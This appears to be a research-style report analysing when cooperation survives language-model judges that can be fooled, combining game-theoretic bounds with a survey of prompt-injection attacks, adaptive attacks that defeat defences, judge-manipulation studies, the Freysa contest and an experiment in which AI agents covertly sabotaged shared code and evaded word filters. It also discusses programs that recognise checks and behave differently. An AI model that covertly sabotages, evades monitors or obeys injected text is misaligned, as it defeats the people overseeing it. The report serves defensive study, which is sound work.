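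| Open Strategy Dictator Game | The opponent's full policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Points | A reviewer rejected clear injections |
| MIT competition | The opponent's messages | Language models | Recognition, a course and summit admission | Injection was among the tactics used |
| Magentic Marketplace | Other agents' messages | Language models | Simulated payments | Researchers set up the attacks |

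The Dictator Game is the closest in form to the case this report covers, but its organisers removed the most obvious attacks before play. Its results can therefore show how a model handles honest or mildly self-serving policies, but they provide little evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The MIT competition allowed an injection to compete and showed that it gave the attacker an advantage, but the opponents were agents from early 2025 that could not see the attacker's instructions.

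Small prizes also limit what can be learned from the absence of an attack, because few people will spend hundreds of trials refining one for points or a course. DanielLC suggested having language models write the entries and studying which ones succeed. This would make a long search much easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did write their own entries, but no language model judged them during play.

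A contest to fill the gap would publish every policy and the judge's prompt, accept entries without screening, and run each match many times so that luck did not decide the result. It could use Oesterheld's two groups to remove the reward for spite. The organisers would also need to record what each submission did alongside the verdict it received, because both a manipulative entry and a cooperative one that judges understood could score highly.

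## When cooperation survives a judge that can be fooled

Cooperation can survive a judge that is sometimes fooled, as long as defectors fool it rarely enough that honest play scores higher. No contest has yet shown how often a determined author can fool a language-model judge, but the payoffs determine the rate above which defection scores higher. The calculations below are original except where they name a source. They use the payoffs given at the start: T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector.

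### The highest tolerable fooling rate

Suppose every player is honest and submits both a text that commits its author to cooperate with anyone who cooperates in return and a judge that accepts such texts. If the judges never reject an honest text, each player earns R, assuming the judges also settle the circular question of who trusts whom in favour of cooperation. Michael Glass's 2026 paper on *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* gives some reason to expect that they will. In one case it describes, mutual sharing and mutual taking were both consistent with the text of a reciprocal strategy, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing.

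One player now considers switching to a program that always defects, with a text designed to win acceptance. The *fooling rate*, *q*, is the highest probability with which the judge accepts any text a defector could write. The defector gets T if the judge accepts and P if it rejects, for an average of *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. The switch does not pay if

R ≥ *q*T + (1 − *q*)P, or equivalently *q* ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

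With the usual payoffs, the bound is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A defector who fools the judge 40% of the time averages 2.6, less than the 3 it would have received by being honest. If it fools the judge 60% of the time, it averages 3.4 and does better by defecting.

The bound falls as T, the reward for exploitation, rises. If T is 10, the bound is 2/9, or about 0.22. S does not appear in the formula because a defector who cares only about its own points is indifferent to the victim's loss. Under the rank-based rewards described earlier, a player does care about that loss, and with only two entrants, any fooling rate above zero makes defection worthwhile.

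*Translucent Players* (2016) contains an earlier version of this condition. In its model of why people cooperate in social dilemmas, a player who plans to deviate from cooperation believes that another player will notice with probability α and respond with the Nash equilibrium move. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 − α corresponds to *q*, so cooperation requires α to be at least 0.5.

Misleading text may also take effort to write. If it costs a defector *c* points more than an honest text would, the bound becomes

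*q* ≤ (R − P + *c*)/(T − P).

If writing the misleading text lowers the defector's payoff by 1, the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A reduction of 2 deters even a defector who is certain to fool the judge. But a defector can reuse the text against every opponent whose judge runs on the same model. Over ten opponents, a reduction of 2 is only 0.2 per match, which lowers the bound to 0.55.

### When judges reject honest players

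A judge can also make the opposite mistake. Let *f*, the *false rejection rate*, be the probability that a judge rejects an honest text, and suppose the two players' judges err independently. Two honest players then each earn

(1 − *f*)²R + *f*(1 − *f*)(T + S) + *f*²P,

which simplifies to 3 − *f* − *f*² with the usual payoffs. The loss is surprisingly small because the errors partly cancel out. An honest player loses 3 points when the opponent's judge errs but gains 2 when their own judge does.

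| False rejection rate (*f*) | Honest player's average payoff | Highest tolerable fooling rate (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.31 |

A stricter judge therefore reduces honest players' earnings fairly little. A judge with *q* = 0.6 that never rejects an honest player cannot sustain cooperation, because a defector earns 3.4 against it. A stricter judge with *q* = 0.35 and *f* = 0.3 can sustain it, because honest players earn 2.61 and a defector earns 2.4.

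A player profits from their own judge's false rejections. Each one turns mutual cooperation into a payoff of 5, so every player is tempted to make their judge a little too strict. A player who does this deliberately is defecting some of the time, and the opponent's judge can detect it only by reading the instructions that the player gave to their own judge. If those instructions are hidden, player 2 can submit the same text as an honest player along with a judge that rejects everyone. Player 1's judge will accept this text as often as it accepts honest ones, so with *f* = 0.1 the fooling rate is 0.9.

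Duclaux and colleagues call such a switch an *undetectable deviation*, meaning that the player changes what their program does without changing what the opponent observes. They prove that if both players can always do this, pure program equilibria (those without random choices of program) can produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. The bound on *q* is therefore useful only if each side can read the other's judge as well as the policy that uses it.

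### Why honest players also work on the judge

Suppose *f* is 0.1 and an honest player finds an appeal that guarantees acceptance. The player's own judge still wrongly rejects the opponent 10% of the time, so the player earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, up from 2.89. The opponent's payoff falls to 2.7. The table shows all four combinations, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 writes plainly | Player 2 adds an appeal |
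|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes plainly** | 2.89, 2.89 | 2.70, 3.20 |
| **Player 1 adds an appeal** | 3.20, 2.70 | 3.00, 3.00 |

Each player scores higher by adding an appeal, whatever the opponent does. If appeals carry no penalty and work only for honest players, both players end up with 3 points instead of 2.89, so neither has a reason to object. If a player loses 0.2 points for writing an appeal, adding one is still the better choice for each player, but both end up with 2.8, less than the 2.89 they would have scored if neither had added one.

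Appeals that work for everyone do more damage. If they raise the fooling rate from 0.4 to 0.55, a defector's payoff rises from 2.6 to 3.2, more than the 3 points honest players now earn. Honest authors trying only to avoid a mistaken rejection would then have made the judge too easy to fool. An explanation that helps the judge follow the program avoids this risk because a defector gains nothing by copying it.

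### A population with some defectors

The conditions so far concern one player leaving a group that is otherwise honest. In a mixed population, honest players also meet defectors and sometimes lose to them. Let *x* be the share of honest players, and suppose that judges never reject them. An honest player earns 3 against another honest player and 1 − *q* against a defector, while a defector earns 1 + 4*q* against an honest player and 1 against another defector. Honest players earn more if

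3*x* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*) > (1 + 4*q*)*x* + (1 − *x*), or equivalently *x* > *q*/(2 − 3*q*),

as long as *q* is below 0.5.

| Fooling rate (*q*) | Share of honest players needed for honesty to spread |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 69% |

If successful types become more common, a population whose share of honest players starts above the threshold ends up entirely honest, and one that starts below it ends up entirely defecting. A judge with *q* = 0.4 can keep an honest population honest, but it cannot make a population honest when most players already defect. As *q* approaches 0.5, the threshold approaches 100%.

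Duclaux and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change in simulations without language models. Each program received a belief about which of eight programs it faced, and cooperated if that belief gave enough probability to programs it would cooperate with. The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the belief removed. When programs required 80% probability, every simulated population cooperated fully once the belief removed 48% of the uncertainty, and none did at 47%. The threshold was 14% when programs required only 50% probability, and full transparency when they required certainty. These percentages cannot be converted into values of *q*, because the opponent's program determined the belief and no author could distort it through wording.

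Players in an honest population can also stop checking each other. Glass points out that when there are no defectors, players who share with everyone earn as much as those who check the other player first, so there is no incentive to check. If running a judge costs anything, players have a reason to stop. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a share *u* of players stop judging and accept everyone, the average fooling rate rises to *u* + (1 − *u*)*q*. With *q* = 0.2, up to 37.5% of players can stop before defection earns more than cooperation.

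### The best attack, not the average one

In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their submission, so *q* has to be the highest success rate of any text a defector could write. If 99 texts fail and one succeeds 70% of the time, *q* is at least 0.7. An experiment tries only some of the possible texts, so the best success rate it finds is a lower bound on *q*, and the average may be far lower. The attack rates described earlier can therefore show that a judge fails the condition, but a low rate cannot show that a judge meets it.

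Even the lower bound needs care, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose a researcher tries 50 texts ten times each, each with a true success rate of 20%. There is still an 81% chance that at least one will succeed five or more times and appear to reach the bound of 0.5. The researcher should run the winning text again before reporting its rate.

The maximum may be too pessimistic about how people will actually play, since a text that nobody can find does no harm. A defector without a copy of the judge may never discover the best text, so honest play could last for years under a judge that fails the condition. But it would last only because defectors hadn't found that text, and it could end as soon as someone ran a better search.

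*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, ICML) gives a mathematical reason to expect a high maximum. In its game, an attacker wants harmful answers from a language model and disguises the request by combining *k* "skills", such as metaphor or role-play, from a set of *n*. This gives N = *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) possible disguises. The defender has a limited budget *B* to spread over them. One unit of effort detects one disguise every time, and half a unit detects it half the time.

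The attacker always uses the disguise that the defender detects least often. If effort on one disguise does not help against any other, the defender's best response is to spread the budget evenly. For an attacker with a single goal, Wu and colleagues' result then reduces to a success rate of

1 − *B*/N.

In a program game the attacker has a single goal, to win acceptance while defecting, so this success rate corresponds to *q*. With ten skills and a budget of 5, the rate is 50% for disguises that use one skill, 89% for pairs (N = 45) and 96% for triples (N = 120). To keep *q* at 0.5 against triples, the defender would need a budget of 60. The attacker succeeds even more often if it has several goals and the defender cannot tell which is most likely.

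The paper also proves that this ideal attacker does at least as well as any attack that uses one fixed disguise or searches for a good one using feedback. The results of existing methods of both kinds are therefore lower bounds on how well an attack can do.

This result depends on the assumption that learning to detect one disguise doesn't help detect the others. If effort on any disguise protected equally against all of them, a single unit of budget would bring *q* down to zero. Real defences lie somewhere in between, and the paper's experiments suggest that defending against one disguise helps somewhat against others. Against GPT-3.5 with a filter, the share of attempts that produced a useful answer was 20% when the attacker could choose from two skills, 31% with five, 45% with ten and 50% with pairs of skills. Starting from 20% with two skills, the formula would give 84% with ten. The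 comparison is rough, because some attempts that passed the filter failed to produce a useful answer.

Wu and colleagues note that piling on disguises can make the model's answer less useful to the attacker. This is less of a problem in a program game, because a defecting program earns the same 5 points however many layers of comments surround it. With a written policy, though, the disguise may also affect how the player's own model behaves.

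Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker. The defender lets some attacks appear to succeed, returns harmless but useless answers, and concentrates its budget on the false weak points this creates. In their model, the number of disguises then no longer matters. Player 1 could similarly try giving false verdicts to anyone who tests texts on the judge before a match, but this would not work on an opponent who has an exact copy of the judge.

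### A fixed judge and a rational reader

A judge is usually fixed before the opponent writes, so *q* can stay high. For example, if a moral argument about trust makes a judge more likely to accept, defectors will all learn to include it, but the judge will keep responding to it as before.

A rational reader would consider who writes such arguments. If half of all authors are defectors, and 90% of honest authors but only 30% of defectors include the argument, a text that contains it has a 75% chance of being honest. Once 90% of defectors include it too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before reading, so the reader ignores the argument. Particular texts can still mislead this reader, but no type of text can do so systematically.

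Economists study this problem in the theory of cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the value of some quantity and reports it to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only a range containing the value. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

Farrell and Rabin explain why vagueness helps keep claims truthful. If a job applicant always exaggerates her ability by a little, the employer can subtract that amount from her claim, but she can then exaggerate by more, and so on indefinitely. If the employer recognises only a few broad claims, such as "average" and "excellent", claiming the next level up may put her in a job she cannot do, so she has a reason to be truthful.

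The Prisoner's Dilemma lacks this partial alignment of interests, because a defector wants to be believed as much as an honest player does. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that in a game with the same feature, free messages carry no information in any stationary equilibrium, because every type of sender prefers a cooperative receiver. Economists call this *babbling*.

Rational scepticism alone therefore does not produce cooperation. If a reader has only cheap talk to go on, any rule will treat honest players and defectors alike. Accepting them all would give everyone a reason to defect, so the reader has to reject them all, and each player gets 1. A naive judge with a fooling rate of 0.3 does better than this perfectly sceptical reader, because honest players who rely on it earn 3 and have no reason to switch.

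Source text differs from cheap talk because part of it determines what the player does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Comments and appeals in a program are cheap talk. The code that runs is closer to verifiable disclosure, though an author can make it hard to follow. A rational reader would ignore the comments and trace the code. Since the natural response to withheld information is to assume the worst, the reader would also reject any program too tangled to trace, which would give honest authors a strong reason to write clearly.

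Real readers fall short of this standard. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews evidence that people often trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that people sometimes discount messages too heavily, and that researchers are still studying whether language models share these biases. Player 1 can move a fixed judge closer to the rational reader by revising the judge's instructions after each round, if another round follows.

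### Text that is costly to fake

Costs can make a message informative where free talk is not. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of *signalling*, an able worker gets an expensive education because less able workers would find it too costly to imitate. The cost has to differ between the types. If an honest player pays *k*ₕ for a signal that guarantees acceptance, and a defector pays *k*ᵈ for the same signal, honesty is the better choice only if

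R − *k*ₕ ≥ T − *k*ᵈ, or equivalently *k*ᵈ − *k*ₕ ≥ T − R = 2.

A long, polished essay about cooperation fails this test, because a defector can write one as easily as an honest author can. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* shows that even a very small difference in cost between honest and dishonest senders can make messages partly informative, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a difference below 2 points will not deter a defector who is sure to be believed. An instruction to reciprocate passes the test if the player's own program obeys it, because a defector who copied it would give up the 2 extra points from defecting.

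*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) looks at costs from the judge's side. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may alter their features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Rejection is worth −1 to Contestant and acceptance +1, so Contestant makes a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance whenever it costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what Contestant deserved before the change.

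Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts academic success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. When costs are this simple, Jury's best rule is a threshold, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) explains. If the school wants homes with at least 100 books, and families are willing to buy up to 80 more to get in, it should require 180. Families that start with fewer than 100 will not find it worthwhile to reach 180.

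The families who deserved a place now have to buy 80 books that nobody will read. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* cites later studies which found that making a classifier more accurate in this way can increase the burden on the people it judges and make it less fair. A stricter judge in a program game would likewise burden honest players, by wrongly rejecting them or making them work harder to write to a higher standard.

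The method also needs features that are hard to fake. If an author can effortlessly turn any text into any other, everybody will submit the same text as soon as Jury accepts it. Raising the standard for comments is therefore pointless. A judge should instead give weight to the code that runs, which a defector cannot change freely without giving up defection. This gives the judge an advantage over the school, because buying books does not make a child a better student.

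Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the judge's rule secret is not a robust solution, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from past decisions. They also prove that when costs have no simple structure, even closely approximating the best public rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a *locally* optimal rule, one that no small change would improve.

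### Checking some of the submissions

A player who cannot make the judge hard to fool could check some submissions by a more reliable method. Suppose a check always reveals whether a submission will defect, and player 1 checks a random share *s* of opponents before moving. A defector then fools player 1 only if there is no check and the judge errs, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)*q*. Honest play is stable if

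(1 − *s*)*q* ≤ 0.5, or equivalently *s* ≥ 1 − 0.5/*q*.

With *q* = 0.9, player 1 has to check at least 44% of submissions. The minimum is 17% at *q* = 0.6, and only 50% even if defectors can always fool the judge. Higher stakes raise the minimum, to 75% if T is 10 and *q* = 0.9. If an organiser disqualifies defectors caught by a check, leaving them with 0 instead of 1, the minimum with the usual payoffs and *q* = 0.9 falls from 44% to 35%.

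These figures assume that checks never fail. If a check catches only 80% of defectors, the required share at *q* = 0.9 rises from 44% to 56%. Player 1 must also choose which matches to check unpredictably, because a defector who knows which ones will be checked can cooperate in only those.

A program may be able to recognise when it is being checked. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a player who sees only how a program behaves on test inputs learns nothing about its behaviour on other inputs. Tests deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real match. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to evaluation awareness, the concern that AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test. If a defecting program always recognises a check and cooperates during it, player 1 could check every submission and still lose.

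### Where play goes when the bound fails

If *q* is above 0.5 and there are no checks or extra costs, defectors earn more than honest players in every mix, and the population moves to mutual defection. It then tends to stay there even if the judges improve. A lone honest player among defectors earns 1 − *q*, while the defectors earn 1 each, so any fooling rate above zero puts the first honest player at a disadvantage. For honesty to spread, a group larger than the share in the population table has to switch together.

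Players can also fall back on exact-match programs, whose fooling rate is zero. If a share *m* of the population submits the same exact-match program and everyone else defects, a matching player earns 3*m* + (1 − *m*) = 1 + 2*m*, and a defector earns 1. Matching players earn more than defectors however few they are, so they can spread even when they start as a very small share of a population where players who rely on a weak judge would die out.

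Exact-match programs lose cooperation with honest strangers. The strict judge described earlier, with *q* = 0.35 and *f* = 0.3, gives honest players an average of 2.61 without any prior agreement on a text. An exact-match program that earns 1 from opponents with different texts does as well only if about 80% of opponents submit the same text. A player with access to such a judge should therefore usually prefer it. If every available judge is too easy to fool, publishing a standard text for others to copy is better.

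## Judges that read text more safely

A player who wants to cooperate with strangers still needs a language model to read their source text, so the player has to make that model harder to fool. The player can change what the model sees, choose the model more carefully or ask several models. Most of these changes also make the judge reject more honest players, and a defence that stops known attacks may fail against an author who knows about it.

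### Giving the judge less to read

Player 1's software can edit player 2's source text before the judge sees it. It can delete the comments, which are the easiest place to put false descriptions, appeals and embedded instructions. It can also replace names, which can carry the same content, with meaningless ones, and delete decoy functions that the program never calls. Printed messages need to be deleted or replaced too, since false ones did nearly as much damage as false comments in Lam and colleagues' tests.

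An ordinary program can make these edits, so no wording in the source text can prevent them. They reduce a strong model's accuracy only slightly; o4-mini lost 3.4 points on SPARC when every name was replaced. They also prevent honest authors from explaining a difficult loop. The software should edit only the judge's copy, in case the program being judged reads its own text. The method fails on written policies and on code that contains a prompt, because deleting the prose would delete the policy.

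The experiments that removed comments and names did not involve authors who expected the removal. An author who expected it would put the deception in code that runs, by tangling the logic or writing a rare condition that the judge is likely to misread.

Filters that look for particular words are easier to get around. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an experiment in which 12 AI agents built a role-playing game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a 1 had to add a reference to eggs without the others noticing. The agents wrote programs to scan new code for egg-related words and extended the list whenever they caught a saboteur using a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 got past every filter by drawing a shape instead of using a word.

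An organiser could go further and accept only a fixed form. Suppose each player states one move, C or D, against each of four kinds of opponent: unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, reciprocators and everyone else. Of the 16 ways to fill in the form, CCCC is the unconditional cooperator, DDDD is the unconditional defector, CDCD is the reciprocator, and the other 13 count as "everyone else". An ordinary program can look up both players' kinds and read off their moves, so the fooling rate is zero. Two reciprocators get 3 each, and neither can get more by filling in the form differently.

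The form can't express most of what people might want to say. A player who submits CCCD cooperates with a reciprocator, but the reciprocator defects because CCCD falls under "everyone else". Players also have to agree on the form in advance, although they need not agree on a policy. A small policy language with conditions but no comments or free text would be a compromise. It would express more than the form and give a model far less to misread than Python or English.

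### Marking the submission as data

Player 1 can also leave the text intact and tell the judge to treat it as evidence. *Spotlighting* marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the trusted instructions after the untrusted text. The numbered lines in the Open Strategy Dictator Game served a similar purpose. These methods add very little overhead, but they address only embedded instructions and don't stop a false comment from misleading the judge.

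Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. In one of their methods, a language model proposes variations on an attack, scores each by how close it comes to working, keeps the best and repeats. They tried this search on a benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as email and calendars. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human contestants made 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. A common technique was to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, which works even if the model is still carrying out the user's task.

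Developers can also train a model to ignore commands in data. *StruQ* keeps instructions and data in separate fields, filters reserved markers out of the data, and trains the model on examples that contain injected commands. Meta SecAlign is an open model with similar training. An *instruction hierarchy* is a learned ranking that puts the operator's instructions first, the user's second, and anything in a document last.

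Training on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect against new ones. Nasr and colleagues' attacker beat StruQ in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system prompt. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on the standard benchmark and 96% after a search. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, point out that an attacker can include the delimiters or claim a higher rank.

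### Resistance figures from 2026

Newer models resist injection much better. The table gives figures that their developers published in 2026. VentureBeat reported the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a separate article, the May figures for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for three versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI updated in August.

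| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding task | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
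| Claude Opus 5 | General benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Instructions hidden in material the agent processes | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

Much of Opus 4.8's protection came from safeguards around the model. A player who builds a judge on the bare model may not have them, so the 31.5% figure could be more relevant. Opus 4.6's figures also show that attacks succeed unevenly. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, but with 200 attempts the rate was only 78.6%. Apparently, nothing the attacker tried worked in some situations.

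A judge reading a short program has a narrow task, closer to the constrained coding test than to web browsing, which is encouraging. But the attacks in these tests are meant to make an agent do something its user plainly would not want, such as leaking private data. "Accept" is one of the two answers player 1 asked for, so text that pushes a model toward it may look less suspicious. The figures also cover only injection, and a false explanation of the code can still mislead a model that ignores every command in a submission.

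### The judge's prompt and model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested how much the judge's own instructions matter. Their study covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models. For tasks such as translation and programming, they attached an attack to a deliberately bad answer and had a judge either score that answer or compare it with a good one. The strongest attack, a combination of hand-written tricks, raised the bad answer's score in 94.6% of cases. When comparing answers, the judges failed to choose the good one 51.1% of the time. The 94.6% includes even tiny increases, so the 51.1% comes closer to measuring changed verdicts.

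The success of attacks depended heavily on the judge's prompt template. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, three attacks succeeded on average 1.1% of the time with a template called Arena-Hard and 42.8% of the time with one from Google. For one of the three, the rate rose from 0% to 73.3%. With Mistral 7B as the judge, however, 61.7% of the attacks succeeded with Arena-Hard, the highest rate of the three templates tested.

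Li and colleagues then tuned a template one component at a time, measuring only one attack on one model, OpenChat 3.5. The tuned template lowered Mistral's average attack success rate from 61.7% to 17.5%. On OpenChat itself, however, attacks succeeded more often with the tuned template (6.1%) than with Arena-Hard (2.1%). Both templates instruct the judge to produce its own answer before assessing the candidates. A judge in a program game could work out the program's move before considering its comments, but that step alone doesn't make a judge safe.

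Player 1 can tune a prompt with little effort, and good wording may help against appeals and misdescription as well as injection. But player 2 can search for a new attack once the prompt is public. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who knew the defence, but Nasr and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on RPO, a prompt optimised to stop people from extracting harmful answers. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

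A more capable model is not always a safer judge. In Li and colleagues' scoring tests, attacks raised GPT-5's scores 82.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 71.3% of the time, although GPT-5's increases were generally small. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found almost no correlation between a model's resistance to attack and its capability, size or computing budget across 22 models in a public attack contest. The developer seems to matter more. In a later contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the Claude and GPT families resisted best, and the more capable Claude models were also more resistant. Player 1 should therefore choose a judge by its measured resistance rather than its general ability.

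### Treating manipulation as defection

Player 1 could reject any submission that appears to contain manipulation, whatever its code does. A defector rejected for any reason gets 1 point, so this rule doesn't punish defectors any further. It mainly affects honest authors, who would stop flattering the judge if flattery got them rejected. Flattery would then be better evidence of a defector.

The rule needs a detector. Li and colleagues used translation tasks to compare three detectors with five methods that change the prompt or the text. The table shows six of these eight defences. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time. StruQ had a separate baseline, in which they succeeded 66.3% of the time.

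| Defence | Attacks still succeeding | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenization, which breaks words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Filter for passages of improbable text | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| StruQ, adapted to work without training | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwiching | 63.8% | 92.2% |

For the two detectors in the table, the last column gives the share of clean texts that they let through. The language-model detector blocked a third of the clean texts. Even with that many false alarms, honesty could still be the better choice in a program game. If *q* were 0.27 and *f* were 0.33, honest players would average 2.56 and defectors 2.08. Without a detector, a *q* of 0.6 would make defection better.

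That calculation holds only if attackers do not adapt. When Nasr and colleagues let their search see a detector's output, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of innocent text. The risk of wrongly blocking text is greater with written policies, because an honest policy is full of instructions.

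When manipulation is rare, many of the authors flagged by a detector are innocent, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulative texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one submission in ten is manipulative, a third of the flagged authors are innocent, and that share rises to about 85% if only one in a hundred is manipulative.

The agents in Tekofsky's account convicted an innocent colleague, GPT-5, on much weaker evidence. They could call meetings and vote out anyone they suspected of sabotage. GPT-5 had been quiet on the first day because of technical problems, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with this, the vote was unanimous, and GPT-5 apologised. The agents also tended to mistake clumsiness for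 sabotage. In a program game, that error would harm honest programmers who write untidy code.

Players also benefit from rejecting honest opponents, so they can use an accusation of manipulation as an excuse to defect. A safer rule for code would have the judge identify the suspicious passage, remove it if it doesn't affect execution, and decide on the rest. Flattering the judge would then not be enough to get a program rejected. For written policies, player 1 could at least require the judge to name the sentence it objects to and have a second reader check the accusation without knowing the judge's conclusion.

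### Several judges

If one judge is too easy to fool, player 1 could use several and cooperate only if all of them accept. Suppose a defector's best text fools each judge with probability 0.8, each judge wrongly rejects 5% of honest texts, and all errors are independent. With *n* judges, the fooling rate is 0.8ⁿ and the false rejection rate is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table assumes both players use panels of the same size.

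| Judges | Fooling rate (*q*) | False rejection rate (*f*) | Honest player's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.95 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 2.89 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 2.84 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 2.78 | 2.64 |

Four judges bring *q* just inside the stability bound, but three are not enough. With four, Player 1 pays for four readings, and honest players end up 0.17 points worse off than with a single judge.

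If the same texts fool every judge, adding judges leaves *q* at 0.8. The panel may even do harm, because each judge can still reject honest texts for a different reason. Four judges that share weaknesses but not false alarms would have a *q* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.19.

Models from different companies share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and tried each on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. The contest's overall success rates were between 0.5% and 8.5%, so a text that beats the most resistant judge is far more likely than an ordinary attempt to beat the others. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated these figures. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the 2025 contest, Zou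 put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15–50%.

Attacks mostly transferred from stronger judges to weaker ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Adding Opus to a panel of weaker judges would therefore have helped a great deal, and much more than adding weaker judges to Opus. At the measured rates, a second judge would have stopped 19% to 56% of the texts that fooled Opus, and fewer if the attacker had prepared for both. A judge that reads only the code's logic, with comments and names removed, might add more protection than another model reading the same text, because it would fail for different reasons.

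### A public judge can be rehearsed against

Player 2 can trust player 1's promise to reciprocate only if player 2 can read the judge that will carry it out. But if the judge is public, a player 2 who wants to defect can also copy it and practise on it to find the best attack.

Whether an attacker can rehearse against the judge can matter more than any other feature of a defence. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt, which is well inside the stability bound, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, which is far outside it. A text that works once may fail the next time, so a careful attacker would test the promising texts repeatedly and submit the most reliable one. Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. A program game can tolerate a failure rate much higher than 1%, but only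 if that rate is measured on the attacker's best text and not on the average attempt.

Freysa, a game from November 2024, put a judge with a public prompt and source code under this kind of pressure. Willison (2024) reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that people paid to send messages to a language-model agent that guarded a pool of money, and anyone who persuaded it to transfer the money won. The price of a message rose to $444.36. The 195 participants sent 482 messages before one of them won about $45,000.

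A defender who looked only at the average would have seen a success rate of about 0.2%. The winning message redefined what one of the agent's tools was for, so that releasing the money seemed consistent with protecting it. In the terms used earlier, it changed the criteria instead of dictating the verdict. Freysa's participants attacked the live agent, whereas player 2 could practise in private for the cost of running the model.

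Zou and colleagues describe a 2025 public contest in which people made 1.8 million attack attempts in a month. More than 60,000 of them succeeded, or about 3%. When the researchers collected strong attacks into a benchmark, attack success rates came close to 100% for every agent.

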